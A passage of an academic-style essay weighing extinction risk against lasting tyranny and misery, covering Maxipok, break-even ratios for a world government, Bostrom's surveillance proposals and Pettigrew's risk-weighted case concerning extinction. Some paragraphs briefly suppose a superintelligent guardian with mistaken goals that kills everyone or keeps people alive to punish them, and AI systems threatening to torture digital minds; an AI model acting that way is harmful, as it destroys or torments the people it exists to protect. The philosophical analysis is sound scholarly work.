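Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that the expected good of human survival outweighs the expected bad on most views that judge acts by their consequences. They assume that nearly all the value at stake lies in futures where humans or their successors settle space.

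Brauner and Grosse-Holz first ask what would happen if today's world spread. Most people seem content with their lives, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and wild animals may too. There are about ten thousand times as many vertebrates as humans, and at least a hundred million times as many insects and spiders. In their model, the future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. The square root gives far more weight to small animals, because an animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts a thousandth as much as a human instead of a millionth. They conclude that projecting today's world forward does not settle whether the future would be good.

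Their main argument is about what future people will want. They expect our successors to have powerful technology and to care about things we value, or at least things to which we are indifferent. Our successors are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad, so more of what they deliberately create should be good than bad.

Suffering-focused critics can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Althaus and Gloor agree that the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is above one, and plausibly well above it, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But the argument about what people will want gives no reason to expect a ratio of 100 or 1,000. It also has little bearing on suffering that nobody intends. Factory farming came from the taste for meat, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz use it as an example of powerful tools doing harm as a side effect. In a reply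 on the EA Forum, Konstantin Pilz, Aaron Bergman and others set out several such uncertainties and argue that reducing extinction risk could be bad in expectation.

The two sides nearly agree about option value, here the chance for wiser descendants to decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give it little weight because indifferent or malicious rulers would control the worst futures and would decide worse than we would. DiGiovanni makes a similar argument and adds, following Gloor, that civilizations scattered across space might be too far apart to coordinate even if they came to regret their actions.

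Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that, at first glance, reducing extinction risk looks like a bad idea to people who care mainly about preventing suffering. They argue that two further considerations make it considerably more valuable from that perspective.

One is that the universe may not stay empty without us. On MacAskill's guesses, there is about a 75 per cent chance that another species or aliens would take our place. Even someone who cares only about minimising suffering should then prefer human survival if the replacements would cause more than about 1.33 times (1 ÷ 0.75) as much suffering as humans would. We know so little about aliens that it is hard to say whether they would.

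The other is that most efforts to prevent extinction also prevent lesser catastrophes and encourage cooperation between states. Rozendal argues that reducing extinction risk could therefore be good even if the future would be worse than extinction. Suppose someone scores extinction at 0, the future at −1, and a future that follows a catastrophe and recovery at −1.1. A disarmament treaty might prevent nineteen wars from which humanity would have recovered for every extinction it prevents. Preventing the extinction makes things worse by 1, but preventing the nineteen wars makes them better by 1.9. The argument fails if a recovered civilization would be no worse than the present one.

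Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the value of reducing extinction risk ranges from neutral on some views to extremely positive on others. That seems too optimistic for the strongest suffering-focused views, on which the case for reducing extinction risk depends entirely on aliens and recovered civilizations being worse than we are. The case is much stronger for people who give suffering moderate weight.

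### Which risks to reduce

Althaus and Gloor recommend that people with suffering-focused values try to make the worst futures less likely, which is like removing the worst tickets from a lottery instead of buying more tickets. The reasoning, which DiGiovanni attributes to Gloor and Tobias Baumann, has three premises: we can predictably affect the long-term future, preventing intense suffering is among our most important duties, and the best way to prevent it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. Some futures could contain so much more suffering than others that making the worst ones slightly less likely may do more good than removing all the suffering from an ordinary one.

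In the example of the regime in space, moving 1 per cent of the probability from that future to extinction prevents 10²⁷ person-years of misery, while abolishing the camps in the same regime on Earth, with certainty, prevents 10¹⁵. This difference is why Gloor's side concentrates on rare disasters, and why it depends so heavily on being able to change their probability at all. Daniel rejects the idea that we should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks. Other work would do more good if s-risks had no chance of happening, or if nobody could do anything about them.

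This changes how one values measures against extinction. A disaster shelter may let humanity recover from a catastrophe that would otherwise have killed everyone, but it does little to improve the civilization that follows. On the scores just used, it replaces extinction, scored 0, with a future scored −1.1. The disarmament treaty also saves people from extinction, but it improves the future as well by preventing other wars. Althaus and Gloor do not conclude that anyone should obstruct the shelters. They want to cooperate closely with people who reduce extinction risk and complement that work by addressing what could go wrong if humanity survives. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) also considers extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because reducing one may increase the other.

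For someone who puts a moderate weight on suffering, improving a world authority can matter as much as deciding whether to have one. At a weight of 10, the regime with a tenth of life in the camps scores −0.23. If a constitution that its rulers could not change halved that share, and life outside the camps stayed at +0.3, the regime would score 0.285 − 0.25 = +0.035, slightly better than extinction. Limits on how long an authority can last could matter even more. Daniel's toy example is an AI that automatically shuts down after a thousand years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that. A world government whose powers reliably expired would give similar protection, but its founders would also have to arrange for something to keep the peace afterwards.

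## A world government that prevents extinction but makes the future worse

A world government could do lasting harm without being cruel or stagnant. It might leave people fairly free and happy, but a little worse off than they would otherwise have been, for as long as humanity lasts. Whether preventing extinction justifies that harm depends on how likely extinction would have been without the government.

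### Strong World Government

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought imagines a future in which advanced bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century would fall from 1 per cent to zero. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilization 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

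Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the government, and extinction is worth 0. Refusing to form the government leaves a 1 per cent chance of extinction, so its expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Forming it guarantees a future worth 0.95, so refusing is better. The government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

In this example, the danger lasts for a century but the harm from the government lasts forever. If bioterrorism instead remained a 1 per cent risk in every century, humanity's chance of surviving without the government would fall to about 94 per cent after six centuries. Almost all of a long future would still lie ahead, so the government would be the better choice. Even if the danger lasted only a century, the government would be the better choice if it ruled for less than a fifth of humanity's future.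 For example, if later generations developed good defences against bioweapons and dissolved the government after a tenth of that future, it would reduce the future's value by only 0.5 per cent while preventing an expected loss of 1 per cent.

People who count only those already alive have an even stronger reason to refuse if the government reduces wellbeing. Suppose everyone has 40 years left and the risk of extinction is 0.01 per cent a year. The chance of extinction within those 40 years is then 0.4 per cent, and on average it would take away half of them. The risk therefore reduces each person's expected remaining wellbeing by about 0.2 per cent, while the government reduces it by 5 per cent, or 25 times as much. On the total view, the loss the government causes is only five times the loss it prevents.

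### Maxipok

The example challenges a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls Maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe. Losing 5 per cent of the future's value is not an existential catastrophe, so a free world and the world government are both OK outcomes. Forming the government raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99 to 100 per cent, so Maxipok recommends it.

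To show what the rule leaves out, Forethought divides the impact of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x stands for the action, and b for a baseline in which one wastes the time or money available. The action's overall impact is then:

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

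The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. If the baseline is no world government, forming one has an existential impact of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and a trajectory impact of 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Overall, it makes things worse by 0.04, but only the first term counts under maxipok.

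This formula uses a guaranteed catastrophe as its baseline, so it gives every catastrophe a value of zero. That works for extinction but not for a tyranny worse than extinction. Suppose a good future has a value of 1, and a singleton replaces a 2 per cent risk of extinction with a 1 per cent risk of a regime with a value of −1. The singleton's existential impact is +0.01, but the expected value of the future is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, the same as without the singleton.

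Bostrom defended the focus on existential risk by suggesting that likely futures might divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If nearly all surviving civilizations end up almost equally good, choices made now can do little to improve the future except prevent catastrophe. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, the 5 per cent loss in the example could not last.

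Any sufficiently good civilization might gradually discover and adopt the best way to live. Extremely rich people might also run out of selfish uses for their wealth, so even a weak wish to do good would determine how they spend most of it. Forethought replies that their moral aims could be mistaken, and that they might spend the wealth on endless temples to a favoured god. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The world government in the example makes convergence on the best way of life even less likely, because it reduces the diversity of people who might notice its mistakes.

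The best use of resources might also be a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A civilization would then achieve almost all the value it could if it found and chose that use, and almost none otherwise. Forethought is agnostic about this. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few people would trade ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for three days of the best possible experience followed by years of neutral experience.

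Even if the best use of space is far better than any other, a divided world could still achieve some of that value, because different groups might control different parts of space. If one group in ten pursued the best use, the future would achieve about a tenth of its possible value. A singleton with a one in ten chance of pursuing the best use everywhere would have the same expected value, but a 90 per cent chance of achieving almost nothing.

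Defenders of Maxipok could instead argue that the effects of everything except existential catastrophes eventually fade. If so, the harm done by the world government would fade too, and forming that government would be right. But tyrannies would also fade, so the argument supports preventing extinction only. Forethought rejects the argument because AI could make institutions permanent, and considers some lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

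### The break-even ratio for a singleton that fails badly

The Strong World Government is certain to make the future slightly worse. Other singletons might turn out well but carry a risk of becoming something much worse. Let a good future be worth V under either world order, extinction 0 and a failed singleton D. The multipolar world has a probability p of extinction, and the singleton has a probability q of failing. Their expected values are:

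Multipolar world: (1 − p) × V

Singleton: (1 − q) × V + q × D

The singleton is better when pV is greater than q(V − D). If V is positive and D is lower than V, q/p must be below V/(V − D), the break-even ratio already used for permanent tyranny.

| Value of the failed singleton, D | Example | Break-even ratio | Highest acceptable q if p is 10% |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.76V | Comfortable standstill, if value has a ceiling | 4.2 | 42% |
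| 0 | Earth-bound regime in place of a future in space (almost exactly 0) | 1 | 10% |
| −V/8 | Regime at −0.1 in place of a free future at +0.8 | 0.89 | 8.9% |
| −V | Regime at −0.8 in place of a free future at +0.8 | 0.5 | 5% |
| −9V | Regime at −0.72 in place of a free future at +0.8, if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness | 0.1 | 1% |

The ratio is most sensitive to D when the failed singleton keeps much of the future's value. Lowering D from 0.76V to 0 reduces the acceptable risk by 32 percentage points, while lowering it from 0 to −V reduces the risk by only 5. If suffering has a large weight, D has no obvious lower limit, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as D falls.

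Maxipok in effect uses a ratio of 1 for every existential catastrophe, since it gives extinction and permanent tyranny the same importance. It sets no limit on the ratio for failures too mild to count as catastrophes, such as the Strong World Government. There, D is 0.95V, so the true ratio is 20. But the loss is certain and the extinction risk is only 1 per cent, so q/p is 100, five times the true ratio.

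A singleton that is certain to bring a standstill can still be the better choice if extinction is likely enough without it. With p at 30 per cent, the multipolar world is worth 0.7V, so a guaranteed standstill worth 0.76V is better. But a singleton may reduce the future's value even when it succeeds. Suppose it removes a 10 per cent risk of extinction but lowers the future's value by 5 per cent whenever it does not fail, and D is −V. The highest acceptable risk of failure then falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

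There is no such ratio if V is negative, as it can be on strongly suffering-focused views. If D is even lower, pV is negative and q(V − D) is positive or zero, so pV can never be greater and no reduction in extinction risk justifies the singleton.

Someone with such a view might still want a singleton if its failure would be less bad than its success. For example, an authority that confined humanity to Earth, which most people would consider a failure, might prevent enormous suffering in space. If extinction is worth 0, the free future −100 and the confined one −1, a multipolar world with a 10 per cent extinction risk is worth −90. A singleton with a 20 per cent chance of confining humanity is worth about −80, so it would be the better choice.

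### How each order can fail in the other's way

A singleton can cause extinction as well as dystopia, but the calculation so far has counted extinction risk only in the multipolar world. Bostrom warns that it would be dangerous to create a singleton by force while other powers are strong enough to resist, although trying to prevent its creation could be dangerous too. Once in power, its leaders might approve an experiment that destroyed the world, and no foreign government could stop them. If the singleton has its own extinction risk r, we have to replace p in the break-even condition with p − r, the amount by which the singleton reduces the risk.

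Refusing a world government is not a reliable way to avoid a tyrannical singleton, because one state in a multipolar world might gain such a large technological lead that it could subdue or rob everyone else. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand might have shared the benefits more fairly.

Competition between independent powers can also make the future terrible, even if none of them wins. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considers a population of digital minds that can copy themselves and compete for resources. Minds that spend time on games, art or love may lose to minds that only work. Competition might even favour minds that replace their conscious faculties with more efficient unconscious modules, which could lead to a civilization like the brilliant but unconscious one described earlier. He thinks that under some conditions only global coordination could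 prevent this. A singleton could do this by changing which traits help a mind to survive and reproduce. Forethought is less worried, because it thinks future people will probably understand these pressures and may be able to coordinate against them. But states have sometimes understood an arms race and still failed to stop it.

War could make a multipolar future miserable without causing extinction. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme on avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform civilization. Such systems might fight even if both sides had complete information, could divide what they were fighting over, and knew that peace would be better for them. A rising power may promise not to exploit its future strength, but if nobody can enforce that promise, its rival may prefer to fight while it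 still has a chance.

Rival powers could also cause suffering by threatening each other. Suppose one power cares about the welfare of digital minds and its rival can easily create them. The rival could threaten to torture billions of these minds unless the first power gives up territory. If the first power refuses, the rival may carry out the threat to make its next one more credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends research into AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict. A singleton would have no rivals to threaten, although it might still use cruelty against rebels.

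Other powers might also be unable to rescue the victims. Forethought considers it plausible that a group could defend a star system against a much better-resourced attacker, because the distances are enormous, clouds of dust could protect the system, and the defenders could threaten to destroy its resources. The outside pressure that can end a bad state on Earth would then be much weaker between stars, so a cruel power might keep its territory forever, even if its neighbours flourished.

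Suppose such a power held 5 per cent of settled space at −0.8 and everyone else lived at +0.8. The average would be 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.72. A singleton with a 5 per cent chance of producing −0.8 everywhere, and +0.8 otherwise, has the same expected average. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between them, as would anyone who gave suffering a fixed extra weight. Although the singleton could produce a worse outcome, the divided world is certain to contain the cruelty.

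The table compares five lasting failures with extinction on each of the four views.

| Failure | Typical of | Total view | Suffering-focused views | Person-affecting views | Pluralist views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented world without freedom | Singleton | Better | Better at moderate weights, worse under absolute priority | Better | Usually better, worse if liberty is a threshold |
| Regime with prison camps and an average above zero | Singleton | Better | Worse if the weight on suffering is high enough | Better, unless later misery counts and happiness cannot offset it | Depends on the weight given to freedom |
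| Regime with an average below zero | Singleton | Worse | Worse | Worse | Usually worse, better if humanity's survival matters enough |
| Misery from war and threats | Multipolar world | Worse | Worse | Worse if it begins soon or later misery counts | Usually worse |
| Competition that leaves no conscious beings | Multipolar world | Equal | Equal | Equal if it kills everyone now alive, better if they live out their lives | Equal or slightly better |

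On the total view, an unconscious civilization is worth zero, the same as an empty world. The last row therefore makes an outcome worth zero more likely in a multipolar world, without making that world's worst failure more severe, so we can add the row's probability to p.

The possibility of lasting misery does change how severe an order's worst failure can be. If rival powers could produce a future as bad as one under the worst singleton, the worst failures of the two orders would be equally severe. If that future were also equally likely under both, the risks of misery would cancel out, and we should choose the order less likely to end in extinction. This holds however much weight we give to suffering, as long as extinction is worse than the good future.

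If the risks differ, the choice depends on their sizes. Suppose a good future is worth V, extinction is worth zero and lasting misery is worth −V, so that misery loses 2V relative to the good future. A singleton with a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction and a 1 per cent risk of misery has an expected loss of 2.5 per cent of V. A multipolar world with a 2 per cent risk of extinction and no risk of misery is better, with an expected loss of 2 per cent of V. But if the multipolar world also has a 0.5 per cent risk of misery, its expected loss rises to 3 per cent of V, and anyone who overlooked that risk would choose the worse order.

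Person-affecting views may not treat the failures of a world government and a multipolar world as equally severe. Some versions count only people alive today, and a war between star systems in ten thousand years would harm none of them. On those versions, the multipolar world's most important failure may still be a war on Earth that kills everyone. A dictatorship could also take over within present people's lifetimes.

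### Surveillance in a vulnerable world

The threat of bioterrorism that Forethought describes resembles one that Bostrom had already examined in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For example, if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, governments could not have removed these materials quickly enough, and some people would have used the bomb out of hatred, for extortion or out of curiosity.

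Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

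Bostrom argues that a general defence would need both very effective policing and strong global governance. Policing could stop individuals from making a bomb at home, but it would not stop one state from attacking another if a new technology gave a decisive advantage to whichever struck first. A global authority could ban the weapon, inspect every state and perhaps keep its own arsenal against cheats. It could also compel states to watch their citizens if a single unmonitored laboratory could start a pandemic that killed billions.

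Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" shows how far the policing might go. Everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour, and the officers can question the wearer or send police. The system blurs intimate body parts and reveals people's identities only when they are needed for an investigation, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about 140 dollars per person per year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

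He warns that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every aspect of life. A world government would also be a "single point of failure", for the reasons he gave against singletons in 2005. He still thinks some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He leaves open whether the proposal is desirable overall. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but identifies what a general defence would require.

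To apply the break-even ratio, we have to separate devastation from extinction. Bostrom counts much smaller catastrophes as devastation, such as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Suppose the hypothesis has a 40 per cent chance of being true, devastation follows if it is, and one devastation in twenty causes extinction. If humanity fully recovers from the others, p is 2 per cent. A surveillance state that removes this risk is then worthwhile on the total view if its risk of permanent failure is below 1 per cent when D is −V, or below 0.2 per cent when D is −9V.

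The earlier figure based on Caplan's guesses, that unification adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny, is higher than either. Unification that also removed a 2 per cent risk of extinction would be worthwhile only if the tyranny kept more than a fifth of the good future's value. These are guesses, but they show how serious the risk of extinction must be before a general surveillance state is worth creating.

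The devastation that humanity recovers from matters much more to someone who counts only people alive today. If a disaster soon killed 15 per cent of them, it would be about 15 per cent as bad as extinction. The expected loss without surveillance would be 0.38 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 1 = 7.7 per cent of the loss from extinction, nearly four times the figure on the total view. But this person would also have to count tyrannies that lasted only a few decades, which are more likely than permanent ones.

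An EA Forum post, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technological development will continue. Bostrom replies to the first point that very few might be enough. If one person in a million would use a weapon that could cause such a catastrophe, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone.

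Bostrom thinks that ending all technological development would be unrealistic and would cause permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. Governments could instead restrict a few dangerous technologies, or speed up protective ones such as disease monitoring.

These partial measures also weaken the case for a strong world government. Bostrom suggests background checks for laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA-making machines to anyone. Suppose such measures reduced the 1 per cent risk in Forethought's example to 0.4 per cent without making the future worse. The expected value would then be 0.996 with these measures alone, compared with 0.95 under the government, which could now remove only the remaining 0.4 per cent. The measures might not work against a black ball that needed only common household materials.

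Waiting until someone discovers such a weapon before building a surveillance system could be too late, because the system might take years to build while instructions for the weapon could spread within days. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and not using its full powers at first. This would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to switch it on. The risk of misuse would begin as soon as the system existed, even though it would be useful only if someone discovered such a weapon.

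Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can operate the system, and showing each official only the information they need. Cryptography might make these rules difficult to evade. But they would still depend on the parties staying independent, which would be hard to guarantee under an authority that could monitor and arrest all of them.

He also points out that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. If there was already a 1 per cent risk that governments would build a permanent tyranny after a disaster, and a careful project replaced it with a 1.5 per cent risk, the project would add only half a percentage point. On the numbers above, that increase would be low enough when D is −V but not when D is −9V. The comparison works only if the careful project replaces the crisis project. Otherwise, the first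 system might give later rulers something more powerful to seize.

### A superintelligence as guardian

A superintelligent machine might protect humanity without most of the institutions of a world state. Bostrom suggests that it could guarantee security while people governed their own lives, and that they might hardly notice it. It would not necessarily micromanage or expand its own powers, as large bureaucracies tend to do. If it prevented only weapons and experiments that could destroy civilization, it might reduce the future's value by much less than 5 per cent.

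But a mistake in its goals could be permanent, and preventing extinction is a poor goal on its own. A machine whose only goal was the survival of the species might keep a small population in a shelter. Forethought similarly imagines an AI conserving humans the way we conserve giant pandas. A goal that included punishing people who threatened the species might be worse, because the machine could keep them alive to suffer.

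Suppose the machine removes a 10 per cent risk of extinction, but has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone by mistake and a 1 per cent chance of creating lasting misery. Let a good future be worth V and extinction 0. If lasting misery is worth −V, the machine is worth 0.97V − 0.01V = 0.96V, compared with 0.9V for the multipolar world. If it is worth −9V, the machine is worth only 0.88V, and the multipolar world is better. If preventing the machine from keeping people alive to punish them raised the value of its worst failure from −9V to −V, that would add 0.08V, four times as much as eliminating the chance that the machine kills everyone.

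## Choosing when the worst outcome is uncertain: Pettigrew's argument about extinction

The calculations so far have multiplied each outcome's value by its probability and added the results. Someone could accept those values and probabilities and still turn down a gamble with a high expected value, because she gives possible disasters more weight than an expected-value calculation does. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even a total utilitarian who weighs risk this way may have to prefer extinction, because humanity's future might be long and miserable.

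### Risk-weighted expected utility

Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species, but it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first.

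Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, allows this choice. As Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For three outcomes, the formula is:

value = worst + r(chance of at least the middle) × (middle − worst) + r(chance of the best) × (best − middle)

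The function r rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance of an improvement has a weight of 0.25. For Sheila, the second reserve is then worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 species, so she should choose the first.

Suppose humanity has a 60 per cent chance of a good future worth 100, a 20 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 20 per cent chance of a miserable future worth −100. The expected value is 60 − 20 = 40. If we weight probabilities by p² instead, we start at the worst value, −100, and multiply each improvement by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. The chance of doing at least as well as extinction is 80 per cent, which adds 0.64 × 100 = 64. The chance of the good future is 60 per cent, which adds 0.36 × 100 = 36. The total is 0, the same as the value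 of certain extinction.

This aversion to risk is fairly strong but not absurd. In a 50–50 gamble, p² gives the worse outcome three times the weight of the better one. Mogensen reports that Buchak considers a ratio of five to one reasonable, though close to the limit.

### Pettigrew's four futures

Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. In the best, 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years. In the worst, the same number live in unremitting pain. The other two are a mediocre future and extinction within a century. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily good life. The table gives Pettigrew's probabilities and values, with the weights calculated from p².

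| Future | Probability | Value | Weight with p² | Weight × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long and happy | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Mediocre | about 0.99 | 10¹¹ | about 0.98 | about 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 0.01 | 10⁴ | about 0.02 | about 200 |
| Long and miserable | 10⁻⁷ | −10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | −2 × 10¹² |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the expected value is about 10¹⁴. But squaring shrinks the weight of the happy future to 10⁻¹⁰ and doubles the weight of the miserable one. The risk-weighted total is about −1.9 × 10¹², far worse than certain extinction.

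Pettigrew then considers a donor who can give to a fund that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to one that makes a peaceful, painless extinction more likely by the same amount. The first donation has an expected value of about a billion years of extraordinarily good life. But Pettigrew finds that the second is better if r(p) = p¹·⁵, whatever the initial probability of extinction. This attitude to risk would lead Sheila to take 36 species for certain over her gamble.

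Pettigrew's conclusion is much less secure if the happy future is more likely than he assumes. Suppose the happy future has a probability of 10 per cent and the miserable one 0.1 per cent, which keeps the odds at a hundred to one. Weighting by p² then gives the happy future a weight of 0.01 and the miserable one only 0.002, so survival is much better than extinction. At those odds, survival is better whenever the happy future has a probability above about 2 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on the happy future being very improbable, as well as on risk aversion.

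Pluralists can also resist this argument. If art and knowledge made the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, and their absence did not make the miserable one worse, the donor with p¹·⁵ should again try to prevent extinction. With p¹·⁶, art and knowledge would have to make the happy future more than about eight times as valuable. Pettigrew doubts that humanity's mere existence adds value in the miserable future, because people there never do the things that make humanity worth having. He thinks earlier generations wanted humanity to continue in a good condition, so ending it to avoid universal misery would not betray them.

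Pettigrew does not recommend giving money to hasten extinction, and he says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw.

### Risk aversion and the two world orders

Suppose a singleton has a 90 per cent chance of a good future worth 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a miserable regime worth −100, while a multipolar world has an 80 per cent chance of the good future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0. Both have an expected value of 80. If a risk-averse person squares the probability of the better outcome, the singleton is worth −100 + 0.81 × 200 = 62 and the multipolar world is worth 0 + 0.64 × 100 = 64, so that person should narrowly prefer the multipolar world.

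When both orders will probably turn out well, this kind of risk aversion makes little difference to the break-even ratio. Squaring a probability close to 1 roughly doubles its distance from 1 (0.99 becomes about 0.98). Small risks of tyranny and extinction therefore both count about double. The table shows the highest risk of the miserable regime that would be worth accepting to avoid extinction.

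| Extinction risk in the multipolar world | Highest acceptable risk, by expected value | Highest acceptable risk, with p² |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 20.9% |
| 90% | 45% | 28.9% |

Risk aversion can also count in favour of a singleton. The superintelligent guardian in the previous section had a 97 per cent chance of a good future worth V, a 2 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of misery at −V. With the risk function p², the guardian is worth about 0.92V, compared with 0.81V for a multipolar world with a 10 per cent risk of extinction. Risk aversion increases the guardian's lead from 0.06V to 0.11V because the good future is more certain under the guardian.

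Aversion to risk is different from giving suffering extra weight. The previous section compared a world in which a cruel power is certain to hold 5 per cent of settled space with a singleton that has a 5 per cent chance of being cruel everywhere. Both have an expected average of 0.72, and they stay equal if suffering gets a fixed extra weight. Under the risk-averse weighting p², the divided world is still worth 0.72, because its outcome is certain, but the singleton is worth −0.8 + 0.9025 × 1.6 = 0.64.

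### Looking only at the worst outcome

Under the most extreme aversion to risk, r is 0 for every improvement that is less than certain, so only the worst possible outcome counts. This rule is called maximin. Under it, the singleton scores −100 and the multipolar world scores 0. As with absolute priority for liberty, it makes no difference how small the singleton's risk is.

Maximin also fails to distinguish between world orders that share the same worst possible outcome. If a multipolar world has a one in a billion chance of a future at −100, it scores −100, the same as a singleton with a 10 per cent chance of one. Yet misery is a hundred million times as likely under the singleton. Since no realistic world order rules out lasting misery altogether, maximin gives almost no guidance on which to choose. It would also rank certain, permanent extinction above all of them.

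We could break the tie by choosing the order with the lower chance of the worst outcome. But if nothing else may outweigh that chance, a difference of one in a trillion would justify accepting near-certain extinction. Risk-weighted expected utility avoids these problems as long as r increases steadily. If r(p) = p², adding a one-in-a-billion chance of misery to the multipolar world barely changes its score of 64.

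### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (The Monist, 2024) that even a very risk-averse person need not try to hasten extinction. She could instead work against things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. They argue that, for the same reduction in the risk of misery, making good futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely.

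In the example with a 60 per cent chance of the good future, suppose someone could cut the risk of misery from 20 to 10 per cent. If this raises the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, the risk-weighted value rises from 0 to 17. If it raises the chance of the good future by that amount instead, the value rises to 30.

Someone might answer that extinction prevents misery for good, whereas threats of misery are hard to remove and may come back. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond that people are very unlikely to bring about extinction voluntarily, because so many want children. Any realistic attempt would have to use violent or reckless means, such as preparing for a catastrophic war, and could make long-lasting misery more likely, as suffering-focused writers also warn. This is a strong argument against acting on Pettigrew's conclusion, but it doesn't show that survival is the better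 gamble. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that early extinction might be better than late extinction if those were the only options.

They also show that risk-weighted expected utility can make it seem wrong to wait for a useful power. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that civilizations everywhere become utopias, worth 100 per planet, and a 30 per cent chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100. Under the risk function p², the gamble on one planet is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so a risk-averse person would prefer that planet to be empty. Humanity can go extinct now and leave a neighbouring planet alone, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilization there too.

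Going extinct now is worth −2, because only the neighbour's gamble remains. If humanity waits and would end both civilizations if it could, there is a 15 per cent chance of a neighbouring dystopia, a 50 per cent chance that both planets are empty and a 35 per cent chance of a neighbouring utopia. That is worth −100 + 0.7225 × 100 + 0.1225 × 100 = −15.5. Waiting might prevent a gamble not worth taking under the same theory, but it scores much worse because the chance of two empty planets takes more weight away from utopia than from dystopia.

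Russell's case for survival rested partly on later generations having more choices, so this result weakens that case for someone who accepts the theory. The result might equally be a reason to reject the theory, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave that question open.

### Extinction as a gamble

Pettigrew's model treats extinction as safe because it counts only human welfare. Mogensen argues that this unfairly favours extinction. Animals would still suffer or flourish after we were gone. If a badly designed AI had killed us, it might go on to fill our part of the universe with something worse than we would have created, and its values are harder to predict than humanity's.

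Uncertainty about welfare elsewhere in the universe also matters, even if we can't affect that welfare. Mogensen adds distant life to Pettigrew's model, with a 20 per cent chance that its total welfare is 10²⁵, a 20 per cent chance that it is −10²⁵ and a 60 per cent chance that it is zero. Survival is then better than extinction even with r(p) = p²¹. Without distant life, extinction is better for any exponent above about 1.38.

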